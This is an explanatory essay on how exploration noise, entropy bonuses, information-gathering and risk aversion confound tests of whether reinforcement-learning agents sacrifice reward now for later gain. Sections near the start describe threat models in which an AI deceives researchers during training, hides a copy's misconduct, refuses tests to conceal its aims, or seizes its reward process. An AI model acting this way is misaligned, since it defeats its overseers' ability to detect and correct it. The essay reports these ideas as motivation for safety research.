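# Exploration, information-gathering and risk aversion as confounds in tests of far-sighted reward sacrifice

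## What a reward-sacrifice test is meant to show

A reward-sacrifice test is an experiment in which an artificial agent can choose an option that gives less reward now but leads to more later. Researchers use such tests to infer how far ahead an agent's goals extend. Choosing that option does not by itself show that the agent gave up immediate reward for the sake of later reward, because agents also choose smaller immediate rewards for other reasons, some of which have nothing to do with the future.

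### Reward, return and discounting

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The agent is the system that chooses actions, such as a program playing a game, a robot or a language model working on a coding task. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

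None of this requires the agent to want reward, or even to have a concept of it. An agent that earned reward by collecting coins may have come to pursue coins or the approval of whoever hands them out, or it may have formed a habit that happened to earn reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), a post about agents that ignore the future, therefore uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. This distinction makes every reward-sacrifice test difficult, because the experimenter controls the reward but wants to learn about the utility.

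Most actions have consequences over many steps, so a single reward is a poor measure of how good an action was. The usual measure is the return, the sum of the present reward and all later ones, with each later reward shrunk according to its distance:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the present reward counts, and when γ is 1, a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as one now. Policy-gradient methods are a common family of training methods that adjust the probability of each action directly. In their basic form, they raise or lower an action's probability in proportion to this discounted sum of rewards, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) explains. An agent seldom knows what will follow, so it has to compare expected returns, which are averages over the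 possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ can give up a reward of 1 now to receive 3 two steps later. The later reward is worth 3γ² now, so the trade is worthwhile only if 3γ² is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.58. An agent with γ = 0.5 values the later reward at 0.75 and keeps the 1, while an agent with γ = 0.9 values it at 2.43 and makes the trade.

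The same calculation can be used to estimate an agent's discount factor from its choices. If the agent accepts the offer of 3, γ is above 0.58, but we can't tell how far above. Lowering the offer to 2 raises the threshold to about 0.71, so an agent that accepts 3 but declines 2 has a γ between about 0.58 and 0.71. These estimates assume that the agent believes the offer. If it thinks the 3 will arrive only half the time, the expected later reward is 1.5, and accepting requires a γ above about 0.82. A fairly patient agent with γ = 0.75 would then decline, and an experimenter who did not know about its doubts would mistake it for a short-sighted one.

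### Episodes and horizons

Training divides experience into episodes. An episode is the limited stretch of interaction over which training sums reward and credits it to an action. One game of chess is a natural episode, but the boundaries are less clear for language models. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, so an episode need not match a single conversation. If a model does a piece of work and then, for a separate reward, reviews that work for mistakes, the work and the review are two episodes, even if they are in one transcript. Many transcripts can also make up one episode if a joint result determines their reward.

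"Horizon" has two meanings that are easily confused. A task's horizon is the number of steps or choices left in it, while an agent's horizon is how many of those the agent gives weight to when it values its options. An agent is myopic if it gives no weight to reward after the current step or, in the looser sense that matters for most of the tests, after the current episode.

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and holds that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it. For example, an agent that learns to collect coins in ten-minute episodes may have picked up the goal of getting coins within the ten minutes, or the goal of getting coins at any time. As long as nothing the agent does in one episode affects the next, both goals lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so training does not favour either.

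The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* that people need to know how long an episode is before they can usefully debate whether a model has goals that reach beyond it. The episode's length depends on which consequences actually feed back into training. A designer may call each day an episode even though the learning algorithm carries credit from one day to the next. In such a case, an agent that gives up reward today for more tomorrow is doing what its training rewarded. Carlsmith recommends determining the episode's length by experiment as well as by analysis of the algorithm.

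### The button test

The simplest reward-sacrifice test has one button. *Open Problems with Myopia* presents a version in which pressing the button gives the agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next, while not pressing it gives 0 in both.

An agent that cares only about the current episode should press, because pressing leaves it 1 better off whether or not it starts with a −10 from its predecessor's press. Over ten episodes, always pressing earns 10 but incurs nine penalties of 10, for a total of −80, while never pressing gives 0. An agent that values reward in the next episode at w times reward in this one compares a gain of 1 with a loss of 10w, and refrains if w is above 0.1. The test is therefore sensitive to quite a weak concern for the next episode. An agent that refrains appears to give up 1 now to avoid losing 10 later. The post compares this to the marshmallow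 test, in which a child can eat one sweet at once or wait and have two.

A reader of the post objected that it seems very odd for an action to change the reward of a later episode, since few would regard the agent in that episode as the same agent. The reply was that the test depends on this oddity. In ordinary training the episodes are independent, so a far-sighted agent has no reason to act differently from a short-sighted one. Linking the episodes can reveal a hidden concern for the future. The reply cited an earlier test based on the same principle, a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its later self.

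Even in this simple setting, an agent may refrain from pressing the button for more than one reason. Suppose the agents in successive episodes reason alike and know it. An agent that presses can infer that its predecessor also pressed, so its reward for the current episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it can infer that its predecessor did too, so its reward is 0. Refraining therefore looks better by 9, counting only the current episode. This reasoning, called superrationality, gives an agent a reason to refrain even if it has no interest in later reward. Uncertainty about which time step it is in can also give it a reason to refrain.

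The agent may also simply have the goal of not pressing the button, which it can satisfy completely in the present. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent is myopic. It describes such contrived goals as unlikely to matter in practice, which seems fair for "never press the button". Still, every conclusion from the test depends on an assumption about what the agent values. The post assumes that the agent maximises reward, which is a substantial assumption for a trained neural network.

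### Why researchers want such tests

The button test addresses the worry that an AI system might deceive researchers by behaving well during training so that its real aims survive, then pursuing those aims afterwards. Such a system gives up something now for a later benefit, just like an agent that doesn't press the button. If researchers could establish that a system never makes such sacrifices, they would have ruled out one of the main motives for deceiving them.

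Testing for the full pattern is hard because a system that is deceiving its developers will also try to defeat the test. Carlsmith therefore proposes studying the components separately, including goals that extend beyond the episode. He suggests training models on episodes of different lengths, before they understand that they are in training, and seeing how far ahead their goals reach in new situations. A model without that understanding has no reason to disguise its preferences, but it does need enough sense of time and ability to plan to consider questions such as whether to sacrifice x gold coins now for y gold coins later. Once researchers can measure how far ahead a model's goals reach, he suggests they try to train the goals to stay within the episode and check whether the training worked.

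By 2026 the discussion had turned to AI systems that pursue reward itself. A within-episode reward seeker cares only about the reward for its current episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker also cares about reward in other episodes, such as the reward later copies of the same model will receive. The two are hard to tell apart in most training, but their behavior can differ when a model has to check the work of another copy of itself. The within-episode seeker reports the copy's misconduct, because accurate reporting is rewarded. The beyond-episode seeker may keep quiet and accept a lower score if it expects the report to reduce other copies' reward by more. An episode can be long, however. Redwood Research points out that a model which takes its entire deployment to be one episode could have time for very ambitious plans, including seizing control of the process that assigns its reward.

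The same essay describes a proposed check structured like the button test. In an "honest test", developers openly offer a model high reward for conduct that will lead them to withdraw or retrain it. A model that wants reward on the current episode should take the offer. An "influence-seeker", a model that aims to keep shaping what the AI does, should refuse in order to keep that aim hidden. A refusal is ambiguous here too, because the model may decline out of doubt that the developers will let it keep the reward, as the sceptical agent does in the discounting example.

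In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), the Redwood researcher Alex Mallen considers how distant a reward can be and still affect a model's behaviour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) summarises the argument. Whoever ends up in power may later reward the AI systems that helped them, since doing so would take very few of their resources. A model that responds to that prospect, unlike one that responds only to near-term reward, could work against its developers without anyone having contacted it. The argument is speculative, but it gives developers a concrete reason to measure how far into the future a reward can be and still influence a model.

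In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model what its grader, the system that assigns reward, prefers and what another authority prefers. They then observed which of the two the model sided with. Successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run sided more with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Both experiments test whom the model tries to please, but neither shows why. Apollo Research, one of the two organisations behind the original study, acknowledges in a follow-up, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, that all its results fit both a model that pleases the grader as an end in itself and a model that does so now to accomplish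 something else later. The second would be far more worrying, and one way to look for it is a sound reward-sacrifice test, which researchers do not yet have.

### Investment and its rivals

What such a test is looking for needs a stricter name than "sacrifice". A choice is an investment if it meets three conditions:

1. The option has a lower expected reward now than another option open to the agent.
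2. The agent chooses it because of its predicted effect on later reward.
3. That effect runs through the state of the world, and not through the agent's knowledge, the randomness of its choices or its exposure to risk.

The first condition is about what the agent expects. An agent that wrongly believes the poorer option gives more immediate reward has made a mistake rather than a sacrifice. The second condition is about why the agent chooses that option. If the experimenter cut the link between the choice and the later reward, and the agent knew it, an agent that had chosen the poorer option for the sake of the later reward would switch back to the better one. An agent that kept choosing the poorer option had some other reason from the start.

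The third condition, that the later reward must come from a change the agent made to the world, is the most important. Suppose an agent gives up a coin to plant a seed, and two steps later picks three coins from the tree. It gained those coins by changing the world. Now suppose an agent gives up a coin to look under a lid, learns which of two boxes is full, and two steps later takes three coins from that box. The sacrifice, delay and gain are the same, but looking under the lid changed only the agent's knowledge. The second agent is not necessarily myopic, since it may have looked in order to get the later coins. But its choice is no evidence that it would change the world to its later advantage, which is what people who worry about deception want to know.

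Four things other than far-sightedness can lead an agent to take the poorer option. Under random exploration, the agent's choices vary, so it sometimes takes the poorer option by chance. Under an entropy bonus, training has rewarded the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out, so it keeps taking poorer options even when it has learned which is best. Under directed exploration, the agent takes the poorer option because it is more informative. Under risk aversion, the agent prefers a less variable payoff, even if its average is lower.

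A sacrifice is evidence for far-sightedness only as far as it is more probable under investment than under these rivals. In the notation of probability, with P(A | B) for the probability of A if B is true:

odds of investment after the sacrifice = odds before × P(sacrifice | investment) / P(sacrifice | rivals)

Suppose that an investor would leave the button alone in 95 per cent of trials, and that investment and one rival explanation seem equally likely before the test. If the rival is an agent that picks at random in one trial out of ten and otherwise presses, it refrains 5 per cent of the time. An investor is 19 times as likely to refrain, so a single refusal raises the probability of investment from 50 to 95 per cent. If the rival is instead a cautious agent that avoids buttons whose effects are uncertain, and refrains 90 per cent of the time, a single refusal raises the probability to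 just over 51 per cent. Ten refusals in a row would raise it to only about 63 per cent.

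## Random action choice and entropy bonuses

The simplest reason for an agent to take the poorer option is chance. Learning agents usually choose partly at random, because an agent that always took the option it currently rated highest might never discover that it had underrated another. The randomness can come from the rule that turns the agent's valuations into choices, or from a training objective that rewards unpredictability. If the objective rewards unpredictability only at the current step, the agent makes occasional sacrifices, much as it would with plain noise. If the objective also rewards unpredictability at later steps, the agent can come to prefer the sacrifice.

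### Noise in the choice

An ε-greedy agent takes the option it values most, except that with a small probability ε (epsilon) it picks at random from all the options. The partly random agent in the button example is ε-greedy with two options and ε = 0.1, so it takes the worse option 5 per cent of the time. That rate is the same whether the worse option gives slightly less reward or far less.

Under softmax choice, the size of the difference matters. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the value the agent gives the option and α, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. For two options whose values differ by Δ,

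P(worse option) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/α))

With Δ = 1 and α = 0.5, this is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. A gap of 0.1 would raise it to 0.45, and a gap of 2 would lower it to about 0.02.

Suppose a myopic softmax agent can take 1 now, or take nothing now and receive a larger reward later. It gives up the 1 in about 12 per cent of trials, no matter how well it knows the payoffs. An experimenter who watches 20 trials has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one apparent sacrifice. Doubling or removing the later reward wouldn't change the rate, because the agent ignores that reward. Researchers have measured the same kind of noise in people, and language models pick their words by the same formula.

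### A bonus for the current step

Entropy is the usual measure of how unpredictable a choice is. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a), the entropy of its policy π is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

The entropy H of the agent's action choice is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action, and ln n when n actions are equally likely (0.69 for two actions and 2.08 for eight). An entropy bonus adds α × H to the quantity that training maximises.

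Designers add an entropy bonus because a policy that becomes certain too early stops exploring. In *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover*, Zombori, Urban and Olšák (2021) trained a neural network to choose steps in mathematical proofs and found that penalising overconfidence during training greatly improved the prover. They contrast this with raising the softmax temperature after training, which flattens every choice alike, whereas the bonus lets the network stay certain in obvious situations and uncertain elsewhere. An agent trained this way may therefore act more randomly in an unfamiliar reward-sacrifice test than in the tasks used to measure its randomness.

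The bonus has an exact effect on a single choice, which Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive. For any policy π,

Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π) = α ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α) − α KL(π ‖ π*)

Here π* is the softmax policy with temperature α, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The first term on the right does not depend on π, so the agent does best by adopting the softmax policy, which makes the second term zero.

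The entropy bonus thus trains the agent to take the worse option the same 12 per cent of the time. With options worth 1 and 0 and α = 0.5, an agent that always takes the better option scores 1. The softmax agent averages only 0.88 in reward, but its bonus adds 0.18, for a total of 1.06. It has learned which option gives more reward, but it takes the other one at the rate that maximises reward plus bonus.

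As Schulman and colleagues point out, a bonus of this kind leaves out how actions affect entropy at later steps. It therefore gives the agent no reason to seek out situations in which it can be unpredictable.

### When future entropy counts as reward

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning puts the later entropy in. The agent maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where E is the expected value, sₜ is the state at step t and the sum runs over all steps. The best-known algorithm of this type is soft actor-critic, or SAC, from *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). The objective is still in use: *Drift, Then Spread* (2026) builds a new robot-control method on it.

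Under this objective, the value of a state includes the entropy the agent expects to collect there and afterwards. The resulting "soft" values are

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

where s′ is the next state and the sum in the second line runs over the actions available in s. If a state offers n actions that are all worth q, its soft value is q + α ln n. The state becomes more valuable as n grows, even if the extra actions achieve nothing.

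Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with one action, while option B gives 0 and leads to a state with eight. Every action in these two states gives no reward and ends the episode. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The state after A has a soft value of 0.5 × ln 1 = 0, so A is worth 1. The state after B has a soft value of 0.5 × ln 8, about 1.04, which discounting reduces to 1.03. The agent therefore rates B above A and gives up a reward of 1 for no later reward. With seven actions after B, A would rate slightly higher.

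This agent does look ahead. If γ were below about 0.96, the discounted value of B would drop below 1 and the agent would prefer A. If the eight-action state lasted for five steps, B would be worth about 5 and the agent would choose it almost every time. But an experimenter would be wrong to conclude that the agent plans for future reward, because what it gains from B is future entropy. If the experimenter had placed a reward of 3 somewhere after B, choosing B would have looked like a sensible way to get that reward, even though the agent favours B without it.

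Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call the current-step entropy term an "entropy cost" and the later entropy that enters the values an "entropy reward". They tested the difference on a chain of five positions. The agent loses 0.05 at every step until it reaches the far end, where the episode stops, so the best policy is to get there quickly. But with α = 0.2, an agent that acts at random at first also collects an entropy reward of about 0.14 a step. Staying in the chain then brings a net gain of 0.09 a step, and SAC with a fixed α hardly ever learned to reach the end. When they removed the future entropy from the values and kept the current-step term, with every other setting the same, the agent learned to reach the end. An observer who saw only the first agent's behaviour might suppose that it was accepting a loss of 0.05 a step for some distant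 benefit.

### A problem in which entropy favours the bad state

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, constructed a small problem in which the same effect makes the agent miss the only positive reward. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad one. It then picks another number from the same range. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1. The discount factor is 0.99 and α is 1. An agent that maximises reward should go to the good state and pick a number near 0.

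With a continuous range of actions, the sum in the soft value becomes an integral. Choices spread evenly over an interval of width w have an entropy of ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. In the good state the agent has to keep its actions within an interval of width 0.2, so the soft value is 1 + ln 0.2, or −0.61. In the bad state it can use the whole range, of width 2, without losing more reward, so the soft value is −1 + ln 2, or −0.31. Discounted to the first step, these values are −0.603 and −0.304, so the agent prefers the state in which it is certain to lose 1.

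Neither first move gives any reward, so this is not yet a reward-sacrifice test. It would become one if the experimenter attached a small immediate reward to the negative numbers. If that reward were no more than 0.29, the soft values would still favour the bad state, and the agent would give up reward now and lose more later.

Zhang and colleagues trained two algorithms on the problem. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state, but SAC learned to go to the bad one. SAC's policy for the first move settled with its centre in the middle of the wrong half of the range, and almost all its attempts ended with −1.

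The exact soft values predict a less lopsided result, since a gap of 0.3 with α = 1 would send the agent to the bad state only 57 per cent of the time. In the experiment, Zhang and colleagues calculated values of about −1.70 for the good state and −0.49 for the bad from the policies that SAC had learned. The gap was probably wider because SAC drew its actions from a bell curve, which has to be very narrow in the good state to keep its tails away from the −20. With these rewards, the exact soft values favour the good state once α is below about 0.87, so the example's α of 1 is close to the threshold. But rescaling the rewards brings the mistake back for any other α.

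The same paper proves that, for any state in any decision problem, a designer can insert extra states that change the maximum-entropy optimal policy at that state to any distribution over actions, including the worst one, without changing the policy elsewhere. With suitable rewards on the inserted states, the ordinary reward-maximising policy also stays the same. As in the small problem, the designer places a new state between the chosen state and each of its successors. In each new state, one range of actions leads to the successor and another ends the episode. The designer can give each new state any soft value by adjusting the widths of these ranges and the final payoff.

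This theorem describes the optimum of the objective itself, so longer training or better exploration would not remove the distortion. But the proof shows only that such states can exist. Experiments are needed to determine how often they occur in ordinary tasks.

### Results on larger tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six simulated control tasks. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at making a one-legged robot hop, balancing a two-link arm and getting round a wall, where the additional exploration helped. The tasks on which SAC did worse have moments when only a narrow set of actions prevents failure. In one case, when the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC steered it further off, while PPO braked and turned back.

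SAC and PPO differ in more than their treatment of entropy, so a comparison within SAC is more informative. The researchers trained a second set of values, without entropy, on the data SAC had collected, and these values pointed to the correct manoeuvre. They then made SAC use the plain values wherever the two sets differed greatly. The average score rose from −2,004 to −1,250 on the vehicle task and from −475 to −248 on the quadrotor. Scores varied widely between vehicle runs, with standard deviations of 868 and 725, so the quadrotor result is the clearer evidence.

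Future entropy does not always harm performance. Schulman and colleagues added it to a policy-gradient method on Atari games, with a low α of 0.01, and performance was the same or possibly better. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) studied a version of SAC for separate actions such as button presses, which is closer to the form of most reward-sacrifice tests. On 20 Atari games, removing future entropy from the values while keeping the current-step term improved scores substantially. When α was instead fixed and carefully tuned for each game, the versions with and without future entropy could both do well.

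The bonus's effect therefore depends heavily on its size relative to the rewards. *Soft Actor-Critic* describes the scale of the rewards as an inverse temperature. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing α by ten. If option A in the earlier example gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, the agent would almost never choose B.

### Testing without the noise

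Researchers often evaluate a trained agent by letting it take only its most probable action. *Soft Actor-Critic*, for example, uses the mean of the policy in its test runs instead of a random draw, which can raise the score. In a reward-sacrifice test, this method reduces noise in the choice but doesn't change the values the agent learned in training. The following table shows how often different agents take B in the example above, where A gives a reward of 1 and B leads to eight worthless actions.

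| Agent | Takes B when choosing at random from its policy | Takes B when using only its most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 0% |
| Softmax noise or current-step bonus, α = 0.5 | 12% | 0% |
| Maximum-entropy agent, α = 0.5 | 51% | 100% |

The precaution of taking the most probable action makes matters worse for the maximum-entropy agent. Its soft values for the two options differ by only 0.03, so it chooses B about half the time when it samples from its policy. If it always takes the most probable action, that slight preference leads it to sacrifice reward on every trial, and an experimenter would see no sign of randomness. SAC's policy in the problem with the good and bad states has the same defect, because its mean lies in the wrong half of the range.

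It is also not enough to check that α was small by the end of training. Many versions of SAC lower α automatically as learning proceeds. Yu and colleagues trained one of these to make a two-legged robot walk. The task gives a reward of up to 300 for covering the course and −100 for a fall. After about a million steps of training, the robot began doing the splits and staying on the spot until time ran out, which let it collect the entropy reward for as long as possible. The entropy reward had decayed by 1.2 million steps, but in some runs the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million, so the earlier bonus was still causing it to give up the reward for walking.

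### Why open options look like foresight

An agent that values future entropy steers towards states with many available actions and away from dead ends. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, studied an agent that receives no reward and maximises only the entropy of its future actions and of the states they lead to. In one simulation, the agent moves through four rooms with food in a corner of each, loses a unit of energy at every step and can no longer move once its energy runs out. It seeks out food, although food earns it no reward, because it needs energy to keep its later choices open. It may even pass over a room with more actions for one with a reliable food supply, giving up entropy now for more entropy later.

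Other simulated agents of this kind played hide-and-seek with a predator and made a pole on a cart "dance", and their behaviour looked purposeful to human observers. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) attributes this apparent purpose to maximising entropy over the long term, because an agent that maximised it only one step at a time would not accept less entropy now to have more paths available later. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the approach to agents that get only noisy observations of their surroundings.

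Far-sighted reward maximisers also keep their options open. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in many environments, including many in which the agent can be shut down. For example, if the rewards of final states are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that leads to only one final state offers an average reward of 1/2. A state with a choice of two offers 2/3, the average of the higher reward. This advantage disappears when the discount factor is 0. Among agents that maximise reward, a preference for open options is therefore fair evidence of looking ahead to reward.

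The inference fails if the agent's objective rewards entropy itself. A reward maximiser will give up reward for eight options only if one of them may be good, whereas the maximum-entropy agent gives up a reward of 1 for them even when all eight are known to be worthless.

The agent's preference comes from how the objective measures entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that it disappears if the bonus is measured relative to a uniform choice, which subtracts ln n in a state with n actions. Eight equally likely actions then earn a bonus of 0, the same as a single action, and the agent in the example takes B only 12 per cent of the time. An experimenter who cannot retrain the agent can give both options the same number of later actions, but the number of later steps also matters. In another Atari experiment, Schulman and colleagues compared the ordinary bonus with the relative one. The results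 differed markedly, even though the two bonuses differ only by a constant at each step, because a constant positive bonus rewards the agent for prolonging episodes.

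## Giving up reward to gain information

In directed exploration, an agent gives up immediate reward to try an option it knows too little about, because the outcome will teach it something that may bring in more reward later. A maximum-entropy agent, by contrast, gives up reward for options it knows to be worthless. Directed exploration can be the best choice available, so removing the randomness from an agent's behaviour does not prevent it.

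### A known arm and an unknown arm

Researchers usually study this behaviour with a bandit, a game named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The player repeatedly chooses among several arms, each with its own reward rate, and sees only the reward from the chosen arm.

Suppose a known arm gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. An unknown arm gives 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent initially treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The expected reward from its first pull of the unknown arm is therefore 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the known arm gives.

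That pull also changes the agent's estimate. After s successes in n pulls, its expected reward from the next pull is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so one success raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 and one failure lowers it to 1/3. The agent can return to the known arm after a failure and lose nothing more, or stay with the arm it just tried after a success, because the estimate is now above 0.6.

The value of information is the increase in expected later reward due to what the agent learns. Here it is the expected reward from the later pulls if the agent tries the unknown arm now, minus the expected reward from those pulls if it stays with the known arm.

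With three pulls left, the calculation goes as follows. If the first pull fails, the agent takes the known arm twice, for 1.2. If it succeeds, the agent pulls the same arm again and expects 2/3. A second success raises the estimate to 3/4, so the agent stays for the last pull, while a failure brings the estimate back to 1/2 and sends the agent to the known arm. The two pulls after a first success are therefore worth 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.367. Trying the unknown arm first is worth

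0.5 + (1/2 × 1.2) + (1/2 × 1.367) = 1.783

The known arm would bring 1.8, so the agent should leave the unknown arm alone.

With four pulls left, the three pulls after a failure are worth 1.8. The three after a success are worth 2.067 on average: 2/3 for the next pull, plus 1.5 for the last two if that pull succeeds or 1.2 if it fails. Trying the unknown arm is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.033 = 2.433, against 2.4 for the known arm. A horizon of only four pulls is enough for the agent to give up 0.1 in expected reward on the first pull.

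| Pulls left, including this one | Reward given up now | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.187 |

These figures assume the agent weights all its pulls equally. If it discounts later pulls, then with four left it tries the unknown arm only when γ is above about 0.87.

The value of information also has a limit. An agent that knew the unknown arm's exact probability could always pick the better arm and would average 0.68 a pull, which is 0.08 more than the known arm's average. With three pulls left after this one, information about the unknown arm can be worth at most 0.24, so its value alone would not explain why an agent gave up 0.3 to get it.

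### How uncertainty and the horizon set the price

Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, uses the same kind of backward calculation to compare several tasks that psychologists give to people and animals. He divides an option's value into its immediate expected value, the reward it should bring now, and its future expected value, the reward that should follow if the agent goes on to choose well. In his terms, an agent explores when it takes an option with a lower immediate value because its total value is higher.

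He illustrates this with an agent that has 100 pulls left and an arm that pays 70 per cent of the time. A second arm pays either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, with equal probability. The agent tries the second arm ten times and then keeps whichever is better. It expects to lose 2 rewards during the trial, because the second arm pays 50 per cent of the time on average. Half the time, the second arm pays 80 per cent and brings 9 extra rewards over the remaining 90 pulls, for an average gain of 4.5. The agent therefore ends up with 72.5 rewards on average, compared with 70 from using only the first arm.

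The gain depends first on uncertainty about the second arm. If that arm could not give a reward more than 70 per cent of the time, there would be no reason to try it. The gain also depends on how many pulls the task allows. With only 20 left, the trial would still give up 2 rewards on average and gain back only 0.5. Finally, the agent must be able to return to the first arm. If it had to stay with the second arm after trying it, it would average 50 rewards over the 100 pulls.

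Practice with the arms reduces the uncertainty only if the agent believes their payoffs stay the same. Averbeck modelled a bandit whose payoffs drift over time, then held the two arms at averages of 45 and 55 while the agent still assumed drift. The agent kept returning to the arm at 45 because its uncertainty about that arm grew with every pull of the other. It returned more often with a discount factor of 0.99 than with 0.90. Even after long experience of both options, such an agent would still give up 10 points from time to time.

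In the beads task, a player delays guessing only to gain information. The player sees beads from one of two urns and has to guess which urn it is. One urn is 60 per cent blue and 40 per cent orange, and the other is the reverse. A right guess earns 1, and the player may pay for another bead before guessing, up to a maximum of 12. In one of Averbeck's example sequences, a player who pays 0.005 a bead should wait until the eleventh bead, while one who pays 0.025 should guess after the second.

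In foraging tasks, by contrast, the forager can stay in a patch where each helping is smaller than the last, or travel to a fresh patch and get nothing on the way. It knows the size of the next helping and the length of the journey, so it gains no useful information by leaving. It gives up food now to be somewhere better later. This benefit is called a value of opportunity, the expected later reward from being in a given state of the world. A forager that leaves for this reason is investing in the sense that a reward-sacrifice test requires.

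Uncertainty can affect the two kinds of trade in opposite ways. More uncertainty about an untried arm makes an agent keener to try it, if it has time to use the result, while more uncertainty about whether a delayed reward will arrive makes the agent less willing to wait.

| Task | What the sacrifice changes | Effect of more uncertainty | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | What the agent knows about the arms | Favours the unfamiliar arm | Favours the unfamiliar arm |
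| Beads | What the agent knows about the urn | Favours another bead | Favours another bead |
| Leaving a patch | Where the agent is | The choice doesn't affect later uncertainty | Makes travel time matter less |
| Waiting for a larger reward | Which reward the agent receives | Favours the immediate reward | Favours waiting |

### Whether gathering information is investment

One could object that the agent in the four-pull bandit already shows the behavior that a reward-sacrifice test is meant to detect. It passes up an option with a higher expected immediate reward because of the predicted effect on later reward. It would return to the known arm if told that this pull was the last, and an agent with a discount factor of 0 would never give up the immediate reward. Averbeck's framework treats the bandit and the foraging task alike, because what the agent knows is part of its state, just as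 its location is. On this view, it is arbitrary to count an action that changes the environment, such as planting a seed, as an investment but not an action that gains information, such as looking under a lid.

The objection is right that information is useful to an agent only if the agent gives some weight to later reward. An agent that seeks information because it can use it, and stops when it can't, cares about reward beyond the current step. But the choice shows only that the agent's horizon is long enough to use the information, which in this bandit means four pulls. If all four pulls belong to one episode, training on the episode's return would teach any capable agent to give up reward for information, even one that didn't care what happened after the episode.

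Trying an arm also leaves the rewards from both arms unchanged, so, like the look under the lid, it is poor evidence that the agent would give something up to change the world. It therefore makes sense to count information-gathering as a confound in these tests, even though it can show that an agent's horizon is at least a certain length.

Even that lower limit assumes that the agent wanted the information in order to use it. Many agents are designed to value information for its own sake, and they may give up reward to get it even if they place no weight on later reward.

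### Information as a reward in itself

The exact calculation soon becomes unmanageable, because the number of possible histories grows with every pull and every arm. Designers therefore often use an uncertainty bonus, which adds something to the estimated value of an option according to how little the agent knows about it. A common form is

score = average payoff so far + c × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of pulls so far, n is how many of them went to this arm, and c sets the size of the bonus. As the agent pulls an arm, n grows and the bonus shrinks.

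This kind of bonus is a good substitute for the value of information over a long game, but it doesn't fall to zero when the game is about to end. Suppose an agent scores each arm by the mean of its beliefs about the arm's rate plus half their standard deviation. The unknown arm in the bandit above has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so its score is 0.64, while the known arm's is 0.6. The agent chooses the unknown arm with four pulls left and also with one pull left, when it gives up 0.1 in expected reward for information it can never use.

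Curiosity methods reward the agent during training for encountering something new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes methods that reward prediction error or uncertainty from those that reward novel states. Both kinds suffer from the noisy-television problem, in which the agent may stop to watch a screen of random static because the static is always unpredictable and always new.

Suppose a screen shows a 0 or a 1 at random at each step, and the curiosity reward is the squared error of the agent's prediction. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent gets a curiosity reward of 0.25 for every step it watches. If the agent could earn 0.2 a step by working, it will watch the screen instead, giving up that reward without learning anything. It will do this even if it gives no weight to later steps.

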